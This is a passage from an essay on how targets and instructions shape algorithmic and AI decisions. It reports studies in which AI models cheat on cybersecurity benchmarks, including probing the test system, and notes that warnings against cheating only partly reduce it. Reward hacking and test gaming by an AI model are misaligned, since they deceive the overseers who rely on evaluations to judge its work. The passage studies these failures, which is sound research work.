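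There is some evidence that clearer instructions can reduce cheating by AI models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating rate fell by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%, when the instructions told the models to solve the task legitimately, listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure. Adding a few sentences of instructions is far less work than choosing a new target variable and retraining a model.

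Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test system. A list of forbidden acts is another incomplete contract, because it cannot cover every way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests this weakness by hiding detectable shortcuts in ordinary computing tasks and varying how much the instructions reveal about them. It can therefore check whether a warning prevents cheating that the warning's author did not foresee.

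Asking questions could fill some of the gaps, but only if the model detects that information is missing and someone who has it is free to reply. A model that is good at asking about a case also won't necessarily ask about the goal. Microsoft's diagnostic system asked simulated patients about their illnesses, not what a hospital wanted from the diagnosis. A model may also recognize a goal without acting on it. In Basu's small study, models acknowledged patients' values every time but barely changed their recommendations.

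The opposing argument is that stating goals in words makes the problem harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the care program's bias to a written target, total cost, and then replace that target. A language model told to "find the patients in greatest need" has the intended goal in its instructions, so a manager who reads them will find nothing wrong. The model's actual priorities come from its training data and the developer's tuning, and no document states them.

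This seems the stronger argument where an institution has to explain its decisions, but it doesn't rule out an audit. The test that exposed bias in the cost model compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores, and it works on any ranking, even if no one knows the model's target. An auditor could have a language model rank the same patients and repeat the test. Correcting any bias would be harder, because there is no single variable to replace.

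### Institutions unlike hospitals

Hospitals keep unusually extensive records of what happens to people afterwards, which is harder for courts to do. More than 60% of Americans live where judges use risk assessments when deciding whom to release before trial, according to Liu and colleagues. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records never show what that person would have done if released. In contrast, researchers can follow untested heart patients for 30 days. New Jersey cut pretrial detention by 67% after adopting risk assessments, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

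Colleges and schools know who graduates, so it is easier for them to test outcomes the way hospitals do. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system found little or no effect. As with sepsis alerts, the predictions may account for only part of any improvement.

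The lessons about overrides depend on staff who are free to disagree. One large employment pilot gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended whichever program it estimated would help each jobseeker most. Estimated benefit is a better target than risk, but the caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Where software makes the decision alone, there are no overrides to review and no staff to limit the harm from a bad specification, and an institution may learn of mistakes only from the people who appeal.

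Regulation matters mainly because it produces evidence. Prosecutors published the emails behind the opioid alert, and a federal court made UnitedHealth hand over documents about its design goals. A company that uses an agent to answer customers or sort job applications may never face a similar demand, so a lack of known failures in those uses is weak evidence that the tools work better than clinical ones.

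An institution can ask whether meeting its target perfectly would give it what it wanted, even if it has no outcome data, professional staff or regulator. A software company, for example, could ask this about an agent whose work it accepts whenever the visible tests pass.
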